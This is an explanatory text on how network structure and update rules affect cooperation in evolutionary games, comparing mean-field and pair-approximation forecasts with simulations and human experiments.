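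The mean-field equation leaves out what happens to an agent after it copies the cooperating hub. If the agent's four ordinary neighbours all defect, it earns 1, from the hub. A typical defector beside it earns 2T, with T from the hub and T from the new cooperator, so the new cooperator soon switches back. If two of its ordinary neighbours cooperate, it earns 3, which is more than 2T as long as T is below 1.5. It can then hold out until the hub converts other agents nearby, which makes the group harder to invade. Such groups are too rare to matter at high temptation, but at lower temptation each group makes others more likely, and cooperation rises well beyond what the hub could sustain alone. The equation gives every agent the same average neighbourhood, so it can't produce this feedback.

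Groups also explain the peak. If 4,000 agents changed strategy independently, the variance in the number of cooperators would be 4,000x(1 − x), which is the mean-field formula. If they changed in 400 groups of ten, the variance would be ten times larger.

Floría and colleagues report this peak for only one network size. They would need to show that it keeps growing in larger networks to establish that the fluctuations diverge, so their evidence for a phase transition is weaker than the evidence from lattices. But the transition on random graphs does not depend on the two hubs. Szabó and Fáth report that under the Fermi rule, random regular graphs of degree 4 behave much like the square lattice. *Cooperation in noisy case* reports that when noise is high, cooperators withstand the most temptation on networks with the fewest loops. So under this rule too, clusters can sustain cooperation without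 any spatial arrangement.

With many supporters, by contrast, the mean-field curve fits the simulations well because the steady supply of new cooperators outweighs the effect of local groups. Mean-field theory may also work well for any population whose agents often cooperate without copying anyone.

Mean-field theory does predict some phase transitions. Villegas and Meloni simulated a mixture of two-player and three-player games on random networks in which each agent played about 20 games. In the three-player games, a cooperator grouped with one cooperator and one defector earned half a point more than a defector in the same position. Once a third of the games were three-player games, a state with half the agents cooperating suddenly became possible, as mean-field theory predicted. The payoffs cause this transition by making cooperation the better choice once enough others cooperate. In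 a well-mixed population playing the two-player prisoner's dilemma, defectors always have the higher average payoff, so only clusters can produce a transition.

### A wrong level and a missing threshold

The mean-field forecast can be wrong about both how many agents cooperate and how much that number will change when conditions do. On the square lattice without self-play, at K = 0.1, it forecasts no cooperation at either T = 1.03 or T = 1.04, but some agents still cooperate at 1.03. Measuring cooperation at 1.03 would correct the level there, but would not show that raising T by 0.01 removes cooperation altogether.

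If the power law holds over the range, raising the temptation T by less than 1 per cent, from 1.0256 to 1.0346, removes about three-quarters of the remaining cooperators.

Noise can carry a population across the threshold too. At T = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth report that cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151. Slightly more noise can therefore rescue cooperation at one end of this range and destroy it at the other. The mean-field equation that Szabó and colleagues derive for the Fermi rule becomes, for four neighbours and the weak game,

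dx/dt = −x(1 − x) tanh(2(T − 1)x/K).

The right-hand side of the equation is negative for every T above 1 and every noise level K, so noise affects only how quickly cooperation declines. A sensitivity analysis based on this equation would show no effect of noise on the long-run outcome.

Missing the threshold can be the more serious error, even when the forecast level is roughly right. In the self-play example, the mean-field forecast was 11 percentage points too high at T = 1.4, which might be acceptable for some purposes. But the forecast keeps falling gently through the point where the last cooperators on the lattice disappear.

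### Populations of tens or hundreds

Strictly speaking, only an infinite population has a phase transition, because in a finite one the change is gradual. *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (2012) describes how the transition between defection and cooperation becomes steeper as the population grows. Amaral and de Oliveira found only minor differences between a lattice of 100 × 100 agents and larger ones, so infinite-population results are usually a good guide for populations of at least ten thousand agents.

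They are a much poorer one for a hundred agents. The transition is blurred wherever the correlation length exceeds the width of the lattice, because cooperation then rises and falls across the whole lattice at once. Using the correlation-length exponent given above, the blurred range of temptations is roughly 500 times wider on a 10 × 10 lattice than on a 1,000 × 1,000 lattice.

Small populations can also lose cooperation by chance. If a lattice of a hundred agents has one colony of five cooperators, a few unlucky updates can end cooperation for good, even at a temptation that cooperators in a large population would survive. Such an extinction happens eventually in any finite population with an absorbing state. *Intermittency and Localization* (2008) notes that the waiting time may increase exponentially with population size, which is why accidental extinction hardly matters in large populations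 well below the critical point.

At the critical point, the waiting time grows much more slowly. Villegas and Meloni found that a lattice L agents wide begins to lose its remaining cooperation after about L^1.77 rounds, where a round gives each agent one chance to update on average. That is around 60 rounds for 100 agents and 3,400 for 10,000. They found that in well-mixed populations at a critical point, the lifetime grows only as the square root of population size.

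Long survival is not a sign of safety either. *Environmental vs demographic variability in stochastic predator-prey models* (2013) simulated predators and prey on 10 × 10 lattices. These species do not play a social dilemma, but they can also die out irreversibly. In the long run, their extinction times followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of extinction in the next round did not depend on how long the population had already lasted.

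A single run with a few dozen agents therefore can't show which side of a critical point the system is on. Cooperation may collapse by chance below the critical point or persist throughout the experiment above it. Floría and colleagues warn that such effects could be decisive in controlled social experiments, which usually involve few participants. For populations of this size, the useful forecast is the probability that cooperation survives a given number of rounds, which requires many runs at each setting to estimate.

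## Can a corrected theory predict cooperation on a network?

A theory can improve on the mean-field forecast by also tracking how often neighbours share a strategy. When payoffs only slightly influence whom agents copy, this correction gives a simple condition under which a network favours cooperation, and the condition agrees well with simulations. The correction is less reliable when agents respond strongly to payoffs, when the network has many short loops, or near a critical point.

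### Counting pairs

The corrected theory is the pair approximation. In a network where every agent has degree k, let x again be the share of cooperators, q_C the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q_D the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates. Mean-field theory sets q_C and q_D equal to x. The pair approximation lets them differ, and the difference, q_C − q_D, is the assortment.

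Only two of these three numbers are independent. Each link between a cooperator and a defector has one end of each kind, so counting such links from either side must give the same total:

x(1 − q_C) = (1 − x)q_D.

The two rings of ten agents described earlier have the same x, but q_C is 4/5 when the five cooperators are in a row and 0 when cooperators and defectors alternate. The pair approximation can therefore produce different forecasts for the two rings.

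The theory makes its approximation when a calculation involves three agents in a row. If one neighbour of a defector cooperates, the theory still gives each of the defector's other neighbours the usual chance q_D of cooperating. This ignores any influence that two neighbours of the same agent have on each other through a path that bypasses that agent. A network without loops has no such paths, and random regular graphs come close to that.

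### The rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation*, applied the pair approximation to the donation game under death-birth updating. In each step, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. In social terms, a random agent drops its strategy and copies a neighbour. A neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to its fitness,

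1 − w + w × (total payoff from its k games),

where w is the strength of selection. The derivation assumes weak selection, meaning that w is close to zero and the game is only one small influence among many.

Even nearly random copying produces assortment. Under weak selection, a defector linked to a cooperator is about as likely to copy the cooperator as the cooperator is to copy the defector.

If the defector switches, it gains a cooperating neighbour for certain, the one it copied. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with chance q_D. The number of links between cooperators therefore rises by 1 + (k − 1)q_D on average. If the cooperator switches instead, the neighbour it copied was a defector, so any cooperating neighbours were among the other k − 1. The number of links between cooperators falls by (k − 1)q_C. These gains and losses balance when

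1 + (k − 1)q_D = (k − 1)q_C,

which gives an assortment of

q_C − q_D = 1/(k − 1).

When each agent has four neighbours (k = 4), the assortment is 1/3, whatever the share of cooperators, x. Even when only 1 per cent of agents cooperate, about 34 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours do. Under weak selection, x changes so slowly that the assortment settles at 1/3 before x changes much.

Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. The agent that has just left it was a neighbour of both and gave both the same benefit, if any, so it drops out of the comparison. Each competitor has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has paid c to all k of its neighbours. The cooperator's lead in total payoff is

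b(k − 1)(q_C − q_D) − kc = b − kc.

Selection therefore favours cooperation if b/c > k. On average, a cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival, and the benefit from that neighbour has to exceed the cost of helping all k neighbours.

With b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, a cooperator gains 5 from its extra cooperating neighbour and gives up 4 in its four gifts, so it earns 1 more than a defector. In a well-mixed population it has no extra cooperating neighbour, so over four games it earns 4 less than a defector.

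Putting an assortment of 1/(k − 1) into the earlier formula for the average lead, ab − c, gives a slightly lower threshold, b/c > k − 1. The two thresholds differ because the formula compares all cooperators with all defectors, while death-birth updating compares agents next to the same empty place. At k = 4, b = 3.5 and c = 1, cooperators earn 1/6 more per game than defectors across the population. But a cooperator competing with a defector for an empty place earns 0.5 less in total, because the two share a neighbour and the cooperator has no advantage in the game with that neighbour.

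Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on networks of 100 and 500 agents, with average degrees from 2 to 10 and a million runs for each setting. It closely fitted cycles, lattices and random regular graphs, especially with 500 agents. The fit was slightly worse when agents had unequal degrees and k stood for the average, particularly at k = 10. The rule applies only to death-birth updating. Under other update rules, the threshold can be higher, or cooperation may not be favored however large the benefit.

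### What "favours cooperation" means

In these models agents only copy one another, so a finite population ends up with either all cooperators or all defectors. The fixation probability of cooperation is the chance that cooperation spreads from a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, to the entire population. If the game had no effect on copying, that chance would be 1/N in a population of N agents. Selection favours cooperation if the chance is above 1/N.

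For a network where every agent has degree k, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the fixation probability under weak selection as

1/N + (w/2N) × [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)],

where an agent's payoff is now its average per neighbour. Selection favours cooperation when the bracket is positive. If N is greater than 2k, that requires

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

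| Number of agents, each of degree 4 | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| 8 | None |
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 50 | 4.57 |
| 100 | 4.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.02 |

At b = 5 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation only if the population has more than 32 agents, so it does with 100 agents but not with 20. When every agent is linked to every other, k is N − 1 and the formula gives a threshold of −(N − 1). A negative threshold means that no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation, which agrees with the well-mixed result.

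Cooperation can meet this condition and still be very likely to fail. With 100 agents of degree 4, b = 5, and a cost equal to 2.5 per cent of an agent's fitness, the formula gives a lone cooperator a 1.2 per cent chance of taking over, compared with a neutral chance of 1 per cent. Selection favours cooperation, but the lone cooperator's strategy still dies out in almost 99 runs out of 100. The condition therefore does not directly predict the level of cooperation at a given time.

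Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, extended the weak-selection condition from a single cooperator to any starting arrangement. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against ranking networks by their thresholds alone, because the threshold only partly measures how well a network supports the emergence of cooperation.

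### A formula for any network

Allen and colleagues also found an exact weak-selection threshold for networks whose agents have unequal degrees. Their method traces each agent's strategy back to the neighbour it was copied from, then to the neighbour that agent had copied, and so on. Under nearly random copying, this trail is a random walk on the network. If two agents' trails meet, their strategies came from the same source and must be the same. The expected time until the trails meet, called the coalescence time, therefore measures how long the two agents tend to have different strategies.

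Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average coalescence times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator competes with agents two steps away, since they are the other neighbours of any agent it might replace. Such a rival defects for a time proportional to t₂ while the first agent cooperates, and saves the cost c during that time. The cooperator's own neighbours are one step away from it, and the rival's neighbours are three steps away. The cooperator therefore receives the benefit for longer, by an amount proportional to t₃ − t₁. Selection favours cooperation if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is greater than t₁, this means

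b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

For a network of N agents, each with degree k, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the times t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. For 100 agents of degree 4 they are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold is 98/23, or 4.26, as in the table.

On a star network, a single hub is linked to all the other agents, and those agents have no other links. Every random walk on it alternates between the hub and an outer agent. A walk of three steps leads to the same places as a walk of one step, with the same probabilities, so t₃ = t₁ and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. (The stars in Segovia-Martin's simulations were clusters of cooperators inside a larger network, so this result does not apply to them.)

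A single extra link can change the result. When one link joins two stars with many outer agents, the threshold is 5/2 if it connects the hubs and 3 if it connects two outer agents. With many stars whose hubs are all linked to one another, the threshold falls to 3/2, below the network's average degree of 2. These values again assume that agents average their payoffs over their neighbours. A different formula applies if they add them up.

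Allen and colleagues computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71 per cent of them, a large enough benefit would favour cooperation, and the threshold was always above the average degree. Thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average degree. Some networks of six agents even have the same list of degrees but different thresholds, so a theory based only on degrees can't give the right threshold for every network.

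The strength of links matters as well as their number. Suppose 100 agents are all linked to one another, but each has one partner that it plays with and copies w′ times as often as any other agent. Selection can favour cooperation only if w′ is above 12. At w′ = 100, about half of each agent's games are with its partner, and the threshold is about 4.1. Allen and colleagues found a similar effect in data on zebras and wild asses. A network of every association ever observed was so dense that it behaved like a well-mixed population, but cooperation became possible when they gave more weight to close ties. A list of who has ever dealt with whom can therefore make a population look better mixed than it is.

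The formula is exact only for weak selection, although it matched simulations of 100 agents in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent. There is probably no efficient method that works for every strength of selection, because the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is intractable. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the coalescence method to games that change over time.

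### A population-level equation with corrected payoffs

An equation for the population average can include the effect of a network. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, used the pair approximation under weak selection to derive such an equation for networks where every agent has the same degree k, with k at least 3. It has the same form as the well-mixed replicator equation, but with different payoffs. For the donation game under death-birth updating, a cooperator facing a defector gets an extra

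m = [kb − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)],

and the payoff of a defector facing a cooperator falls by the same amount. For b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, m is 1.4.

| Own move and partner's move | Original payoff | Corrected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate against a defector | −1 | 0.4 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 5 | 3.6 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

With the corrected payoffs, cooperating is the better reply to either move. The agents still play the original game. The correction accounts for the fact that they compete with agents nearby, whose own neighbours differ from the population average. In general the equation becomes

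dx/dt = x(1 − x) × k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

For this example, the network equation gives dx/dt = 0.4x(1 − x), so cooperation spreads, whereas the well-mixed equation gives dx/dt = −x(1 − x), so cooperation declines. The speeds are not comparable, because the network equation leaves out a constant factor that depends on w and k. As k increases, the correction shrinks and the network equation approaches the well-mixed one.

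A forecast that tracks only the population's average level of cooperation can therefore predict whether cooperation will rise or fall on a network, but only if its payoffs are corrected for the network and the update rule. An experiment with two isolated agents measures only the uncorrected payoffs.

In the donation game, the corrected equation leads to all cooperators or all defectors, but in other prisoner's dilemmas it can predict a mixture. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example with payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting against a cooperator, 0 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for mutual defection. Everyone ends up defecting in a well-mixed population, but on a network of degree 3 the equation predicts that half the agents cooperate in the long run. If the payoffs are 15, 16, 0 and 8, in the same order, it predicts that cooperation takes over if more than 5/7 of the agents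 cooperate at the start and otherwise disappears.

### Strong responses to payoffs

Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation for many games under stronger selection. *Prisoner's dilemma on directed networks* (Ferreira, Lipowski and colleagues, 2016) gives reason for caution about the pair approximation behind it. The paper compared the approximation with simulations of the weak prisoner's dilemma under a different update rule, the Fermi rule. Links in the networks ran one way. Each agent collected payoffs from games with itself and four randomly chosen others, and copied only those four others.

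With noise K = 1, the pair approximation predicted that cooperation would die out at a temptation of T = 3.32, and in the simulations it died out at 3.14. At K = 0.1, when agents respond much more sharply to differences in payoff, the prediction rose to about 5, but cooperation died out at 3.11 in the simulations. Without self-play, the simulated threshold at K = 0.1 was about 1.2, also well below the prediction.

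Ferreira and colleagues trace this error to cooperators that have just switched from defecting. When agents also play themselves, a cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 5. A defector whose only cooperating neighbour is this one earns T, so it tends to copy the cooperator as long as T is below 5. The new cooperator has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 2, so at T = 4 other defectors will rarely copy it. The pair approximation does not account for this weakness, so it predicts that cooperation will keep spreading after it has stalled. Loops are unlikely to explain the error, because random networks have few short ones.

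### Lattices and random graphs

The pair approximation describes a regular network only by its degree, so it must make the same forecast for a lattice and a random regular graph of equal degree. In Segovia-Martin's simulations at T = 1.55, most agents cooperated on the lattice and almost none did on the random graph, so any single forecast must be wrong by at least 44 percentage points for one of the two.

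The two kinds of network can also differ in whether cooperation settles at a steady level. Szabó and Hauert's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* adds a third strategy, staying out of the game, to the weak prisoner's dilemma. If either agent stays out, both receive a fixed payoff of 0.3. Well-mixed theory predicts that everyone will eventually stay out. For a network of degree 4 at T = 1.5, the pair approximation predicts that the shares of the three strategies will cycle endlessly. Simulations on a random regular graph showed this cycle, but on the square lattice the shares settled at steady values.

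On the random graph, the approximation closely predicted when the cycles would begin, giving T = 1.467 against an actual value of 1.485. The noise level was K = 0.1, as in Ferreira and colleagues' least successful test, so strong responses to payoffs do not always spoil the approximation. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, likewise found that a theory based on pairs matched simulations of games with more than two players on random regular graphs and cycle graphs, but differed systematically from simulations on other graphs.

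### Larger blocks

A theory can include loops by tracking the probability of every arrangement of cooperators and defectors on larger blocks of agents. A block of six agents has 64 arrangements, which symmetry and consistency reduce to 20 unknowns. Szabó and Tőke compared theories for blocks of two, four, five and six agents with their simulations of the square lattice.

The pair approximation was clearly inaccurate at temptation values where cooperators and defectors coexist. The theories based on blocks of four, five and six agents agreed well with the simulations, and the five-agent theory was the most accurate. Accuracy improved more slowly with block size when agents also played their diagonal neighbours.

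All the larger-block theories failed near the point where cooperation dies out. In the simulations, cooperation declined continuously, following a power law, but the four- and six-agent theories predicted a straight-line decline and the five-agent theory predicted a sudden drop. The five-agent theory was the most accurate away from that point, so a block theory that fits well at moderate temptation is not a reliable guide to how cooperation ends.

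### When agents can switch together

The model in *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how far a correction for pairs can go when agents don't copy one another. Agents on a ring play the donation game with their two neighbours. In each step, a random agent teams up with a neighbour with probability p and otherwise acts alone. A pair changes its moves together only if neither agent loses and at least one gains. An agent acting alone picks its best reply, which is always to defect.

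If two neighbouring defectors both switch to cooperation, each gains b from the other and loses c for each of its two neighbours. They therefore switch if b > 2c. On a network where both have degree k, the condition becomes b > kc, the same inequality as under death-birth updating. In both cases, the benefit from one extra cooperating neighbour must exceed the total cost of helping k neighbours, but here the two agents deliberately create that neighbour by switching together.

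Mean-field theory gets this threshold right, because it follows from the payoffs of a single joint move. The level of cooperation above the threshold depends on how often two defectors are neighbours. If strategies were independent, the share of cooperators would settle where 2p(1 − x)² = (1 − p)x. The pair approximation instead gives

x = [7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)]/(8p + 2).

| Probability of teaming up, p | Mean-field share of cooperators | Pair-approximation share | Assortment in the pair approximation |
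|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.790 | 0.725 | −0.18 |

Das Bairagya and colleagues simulated rings of 100 agents with b = 3 and c = 1. Across the whole range of p, the pair approximation stayed within one standard deviation of the simulated average, while the mean-field forecast was clearly inaccurate at high p.

At high p, mean-field theory overestimates how many agents will start to cooperate. Neighbouring defectors soon switch together, so most remaining defectors have cooperators on both sides and no partner to switch with. The theory assumes more pairs of neighbouring defectors than actually remain.

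## When does network structure fail to help cooperation?

When agents copy their neighbours, similar agents end up next to each other on any sparse network, but this clustering doesn't always help cooperators. A small change in the update rule can remove their advantage, and in one well-known game there is less cooperation on a network than in the mean-field forecast.

### Birth-death updating

The rule b/c > k applies to death-birth updating, in which a random agent drops its strategy and its neighbours compete to supply a new one. Birth-death updating reverses the two steps. An agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. In social terms, successful agents are more likely to pass on their strategies, but the agents that receive them don't compare their neighbours' strategies.

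Under weak selection, birth-death updating produces the same assortment as before, 1/(k − 1). But the share of cooperators now changes only when a copy crosses a link between a cooperator and a defector, so the outcome depends on which of those two agents is fitter. On average, the cooperator has (k − 1)q_C cooperating neighbours and the defector has 1 + (k − 1)q_D, where the 1 counts the cooperator it is linked to. These numbers are equal because the assortment, q_C − q_D, is 1/(k − 1). Both agents therefore receive the same benefits on average, but the cooperator also pays c in each of its k games, so it earns kc less than the defector, just as it would over k games in a well-mixed population. For example, if half the agents cooperate on a network of degree 4, each of the two has two cooperating neighbours on average. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 6 and the defector earns 10.

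An exact calculation for finite populations gives the same result. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, which covers networks where every agent's links have the same total weight, finds that selection favours cooperation under birth-death updating only if −(N − 1)c − b > 0, which is impossible when the cost c and benefit b are positive. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for every starting arrangement on regular graphs.

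Cooperators can gain an advantage only when selection acts in the second step of an update, among the neighbours of a single agent. A cooperator then competes with agents two steps away, not with the defector it is helping. Whether birth or death comes first does not matter in itself. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also considers rules under which fitness affects which agents die. If a random agent reproduces and its copy tends to replace the least fit neighbour, the threshold for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating. If unfit agents tend to die first and a random neighbour fills the gap, cooperation never has the advantage.

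Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, mixed the two rules, using death-birth in a fraction δ of the steps. The cooperator's average lead is then δ(b − kc) + (1 − δ)(−kc), or δb − kc, which gives the condition that Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *Mixed updating in structured populations*:

b/c > k/δ.

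Zukewich and colleagues stress that only pure birth-death updating rules out cooperation completely. But the benefit needed for cooperation rises quickly as the share of death-birth steps falls. On a network of degree 4, a benefit of five times the cost is enough only if more than 80 per cent of the steps are death-birth. If only 10 per cent of the steps are death-birth, the benefit has to exceed 40 times the cost.

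A small change in how agents update their strategies can stop network structure from helping cooperation. Under imitation updating, an agent weighs its own current strategy alongside those of its neighbours. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* gives the threshold for this rule as b/c > k + 2. At b/c = 5 and k = 4, selection favours cooperation if agents always copy a neighbour, but not if they can also keep their current strategy.

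### Agents that work out their own best reply

All these rules limit an agent to strategies that it or a neighbour already uses. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, studied agents without that limit. In each round, an agent had a 10 per cent chance of revising its move. When it did, it chose the move that would have given it the highest payoff against its neighbours' last moves. Economists call this myopic best response, because the agent doesn't consider how its neighbours will react.

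Roca and colleagues ran the model on lattices, several kinds of random graph and scale-free networks, with payoffs covering the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. When half the agents cooperated at the start, the final level of cooperation on every network was practically the same as in a well-mixed population.

Network structure could not have helped cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting in the donation game raises an agent's payoff by kc whatever its neighbours do. Even if agents make errors, their chance of cooperating doesn't depend on their neighbours, so clusters have no effect, and the mean-field forecast is exact when every agent has the same degree.

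The stag hunt is different because each agent does best by matching its partners. When only a third of the agents cooperated at the start, cooperation took over across a range of payoffs about twice as wide on lattices with four or six neighbours per agent as in a well-mixed population. Groups that happened to contain many cooperators survived and then grew.

Roca and colleagues suspect that real economic agents are closer to best response than to imitation, which would make networks matter less than simulations of imitation suggest. This is plausible for agents that understand the game, but best response predicts almost no cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and people in experiments cooperate more than that.

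### Playing with some agents and copying others

An agent may also copy agents that it never plays with. Ohtsuki, Jorge Pacheco and Nowak worked out the consequences in 2007, for death-birth updating under weak selection in a large population. Each agent plays with h partners and copies from g models, and l agents are both partners and models. Selection favours cooperation if

b/c > hg/l.

The reasoning behind b/c > k also explains this rule. A cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its g models than the defector it competes with. That extra cooperator is also a partner with probability l/g, so it adds bl/g to the cooperator's payoff on average. Cooperating costs c for each of the cooperator's h partners, so the gain exceeds the cost when bl/g > hc.

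Suppose 1,000 agents each play with the same four partners. If they copy only those partners, h, g and l are all 4 and the threshold is 4, so a benefit of five times the cost is enough to favor cooperation.

If every agent can copy any other, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. A new cooperator can appear anywhere, so a cooperator's partners are no more likely to cooperate than anyone else's. Here g is 999 and the formula gives a threshold of 999, which is too low because the formula assumes that the population is much larger than g. A mean-field forecast would be right about this population, even though every agent has only four partners and keeps them.

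Many cases fall in between. If agents copy from a group of 20 that includes their four partners, the threshold is 20. If they have four partners and four models but only one agent is both, it is 16. Having fewer models than partners is harmless by comparison, because if all the models are also partners, l equals g and the threshold is h. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* notes that in mathematical models of games in larger groups, agents often copy only some of the players they interact with.

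### The snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 − r and the defector gets 1 + r, where r is between 0 and 1 and rises with how much an agent gives up to cooperate. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies earn the same when the share of cooperators is 1 − r, and the population settles there.

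Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that cooperation on a lattice settled below the mean-field forecast. Each agent compared its earnings with a random neighbour's and, if the neighbour had earned more, copied that neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Roca and colleagues reproduced the result on a lattice with eight neighbours per agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the mean-field forecast is too low.

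A calculation for nearly random copying shows how this can happen. As under birth-death updating, a cooperator and a defector that share a link have the same average number of cooperating neighbours. In terms of the share of cooperators x, that number is 1 + (k − 2)x. The two agents earn the same when it equals (1 − r)k, so the population settles at

x = [(1 − r)k − 1]/(k − 2).

| r | Mean-field share of cooperators | Share on a network of degree 8 |
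|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |

When cooperators are rare, most defectors have none to exploit. Only defectors next to a cooperator can copy it, and they do well by exploiting it. Cooperation therefore spreads less than average payoffs suggest. In this calculation, the network lowers cooperation only when r is above one half, so the calculation explains only part of what Hauert and Doebeli found.

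Zukewich and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, under weak selection, population structure never inhibits cooperation in any social dilemma, including the snowdrift game. They ask whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Under birth-death updating, the cooperator is more likely to succeed below r = 0.5 and the defector above it, both on the network and in a well-mixed population. The network can still halve the share of cooperators at r = 0.8 without changing which takeover is more likely.

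The direction of the error also depends on the update rule. Roca and colleagues describe a model by Marko Sysi-Aho and others that differs from Hauert and Doebeli's only in using best response. With that rule, cooperation on the lattice was higher than the mean-field forecast at high r and lower at low r. Roca and colleagues also found that the lattice raises cooperation in the snowdrift game when agents copy their best-scoring neighbour. So space inhibits cooperation in this game only under some ways of copying.

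### Hubs, and what agents compare

For a time, scale-free networks seemed the strongest case for network reciprocity. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperators dominated these networks in the weak prisoner's dilemma for most values of the temptation to defect between 1 and 2. *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game* (2008) attributes the effect mainly to the large differences in degree among nodes.

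The effect depends on agents adding up their payoffs. At T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours, 20 of which cooperate, scores 20. A defector with four neighbours can score at most 6, so the hub's defecting neighbours tend to copy it, and its score rises further. A defecting hub in its place starts with 30, but as its neighbours copy it, it loses the cooperators it was exploiting, and eventually a cooperating neighbour outscores it. Hubs and their neighbours therefore tend to end up cooperating.

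If agents compare average payoffs per neighbour instead, the cooperating hub has 0.4 and the defector can have as much as 1.5, so the hub's neighbours no longer have a reason to copy it.

A cost for each link has a similar effect. If each link subtracts 0.5 from an agent's score, whatever the agent does, the hub's score falls from 20 to −5, while the defector's falls only from 6 to 4. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* found that these networks enhance cooperation when participation costs are low, but that the advantage disappears when the costs are high. If all agents had the same number of links, the cost would lower every score equally and leave the differences between them unchanged.

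### Experiments with people

Simulations can only show what follows from a given update rule. To find out how people change their strategies, several research groups put them on artificial networks and paid them according to their scores. In each of the experiments below, a participant chose one move per round and played it against every neighbour.

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) reports no significant difference in cooperation between students with fixed neighbours and students with changing ones. The experiment divided 400 students into groups of 16, and each student had four neighbours on a 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges joined. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and the other ten got new positions every round. Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with reshuffled ones,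 then declined in both, and the researchers found no stable clusters.

The students often changed their moves spontaneously. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, although there were only 45 such cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. Traulsen and colleagues simulated agents that copied their best neighbour but also made random choices as often as the students seemed to. The results were almost the same whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled.

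A reanalysis by Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, makes small group size an unlikely explanation. They fitted three update rules to the students' choices and simulated each. None of the rules promoted cooperation on a lattice, even in much larger populations.

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) stayed closer to Nowak and May's model, placing 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and the other outcomes paid nothing, so the temptation T was 1.43. At almost the same temptation, 88 per cent of Segovia-Martin's simulated agents cooperated. Among the volunteers, cooperation started above 50 per cent and levelled off at around 20 per cent after about 25 rounds, roughly the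 same as with reshuffled neighbours. When the same people then played with fixed neighbours again, cooperation restarted at 32 per cent and fell back.

The largest of these experiments also tested hubs. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 students from 42 high schools in Aragón, Spain. They put 625 on a lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours varied from 2 to 16. The payoffs had the same proportions as in the 2010 experiment. Cooperation followed nearly the same course on both networks, falling quickly from about 60 to about 40 per cent and then drifting down towards 30 over 51 rounds.

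Participants then played another 59 rounds with reshuffled neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, who reran the experiment with language models, report the human averages over all rounds:

| Network | Fixed neighbours | Reshuffled neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Unequal degrees | 40.5% | 32.2% |

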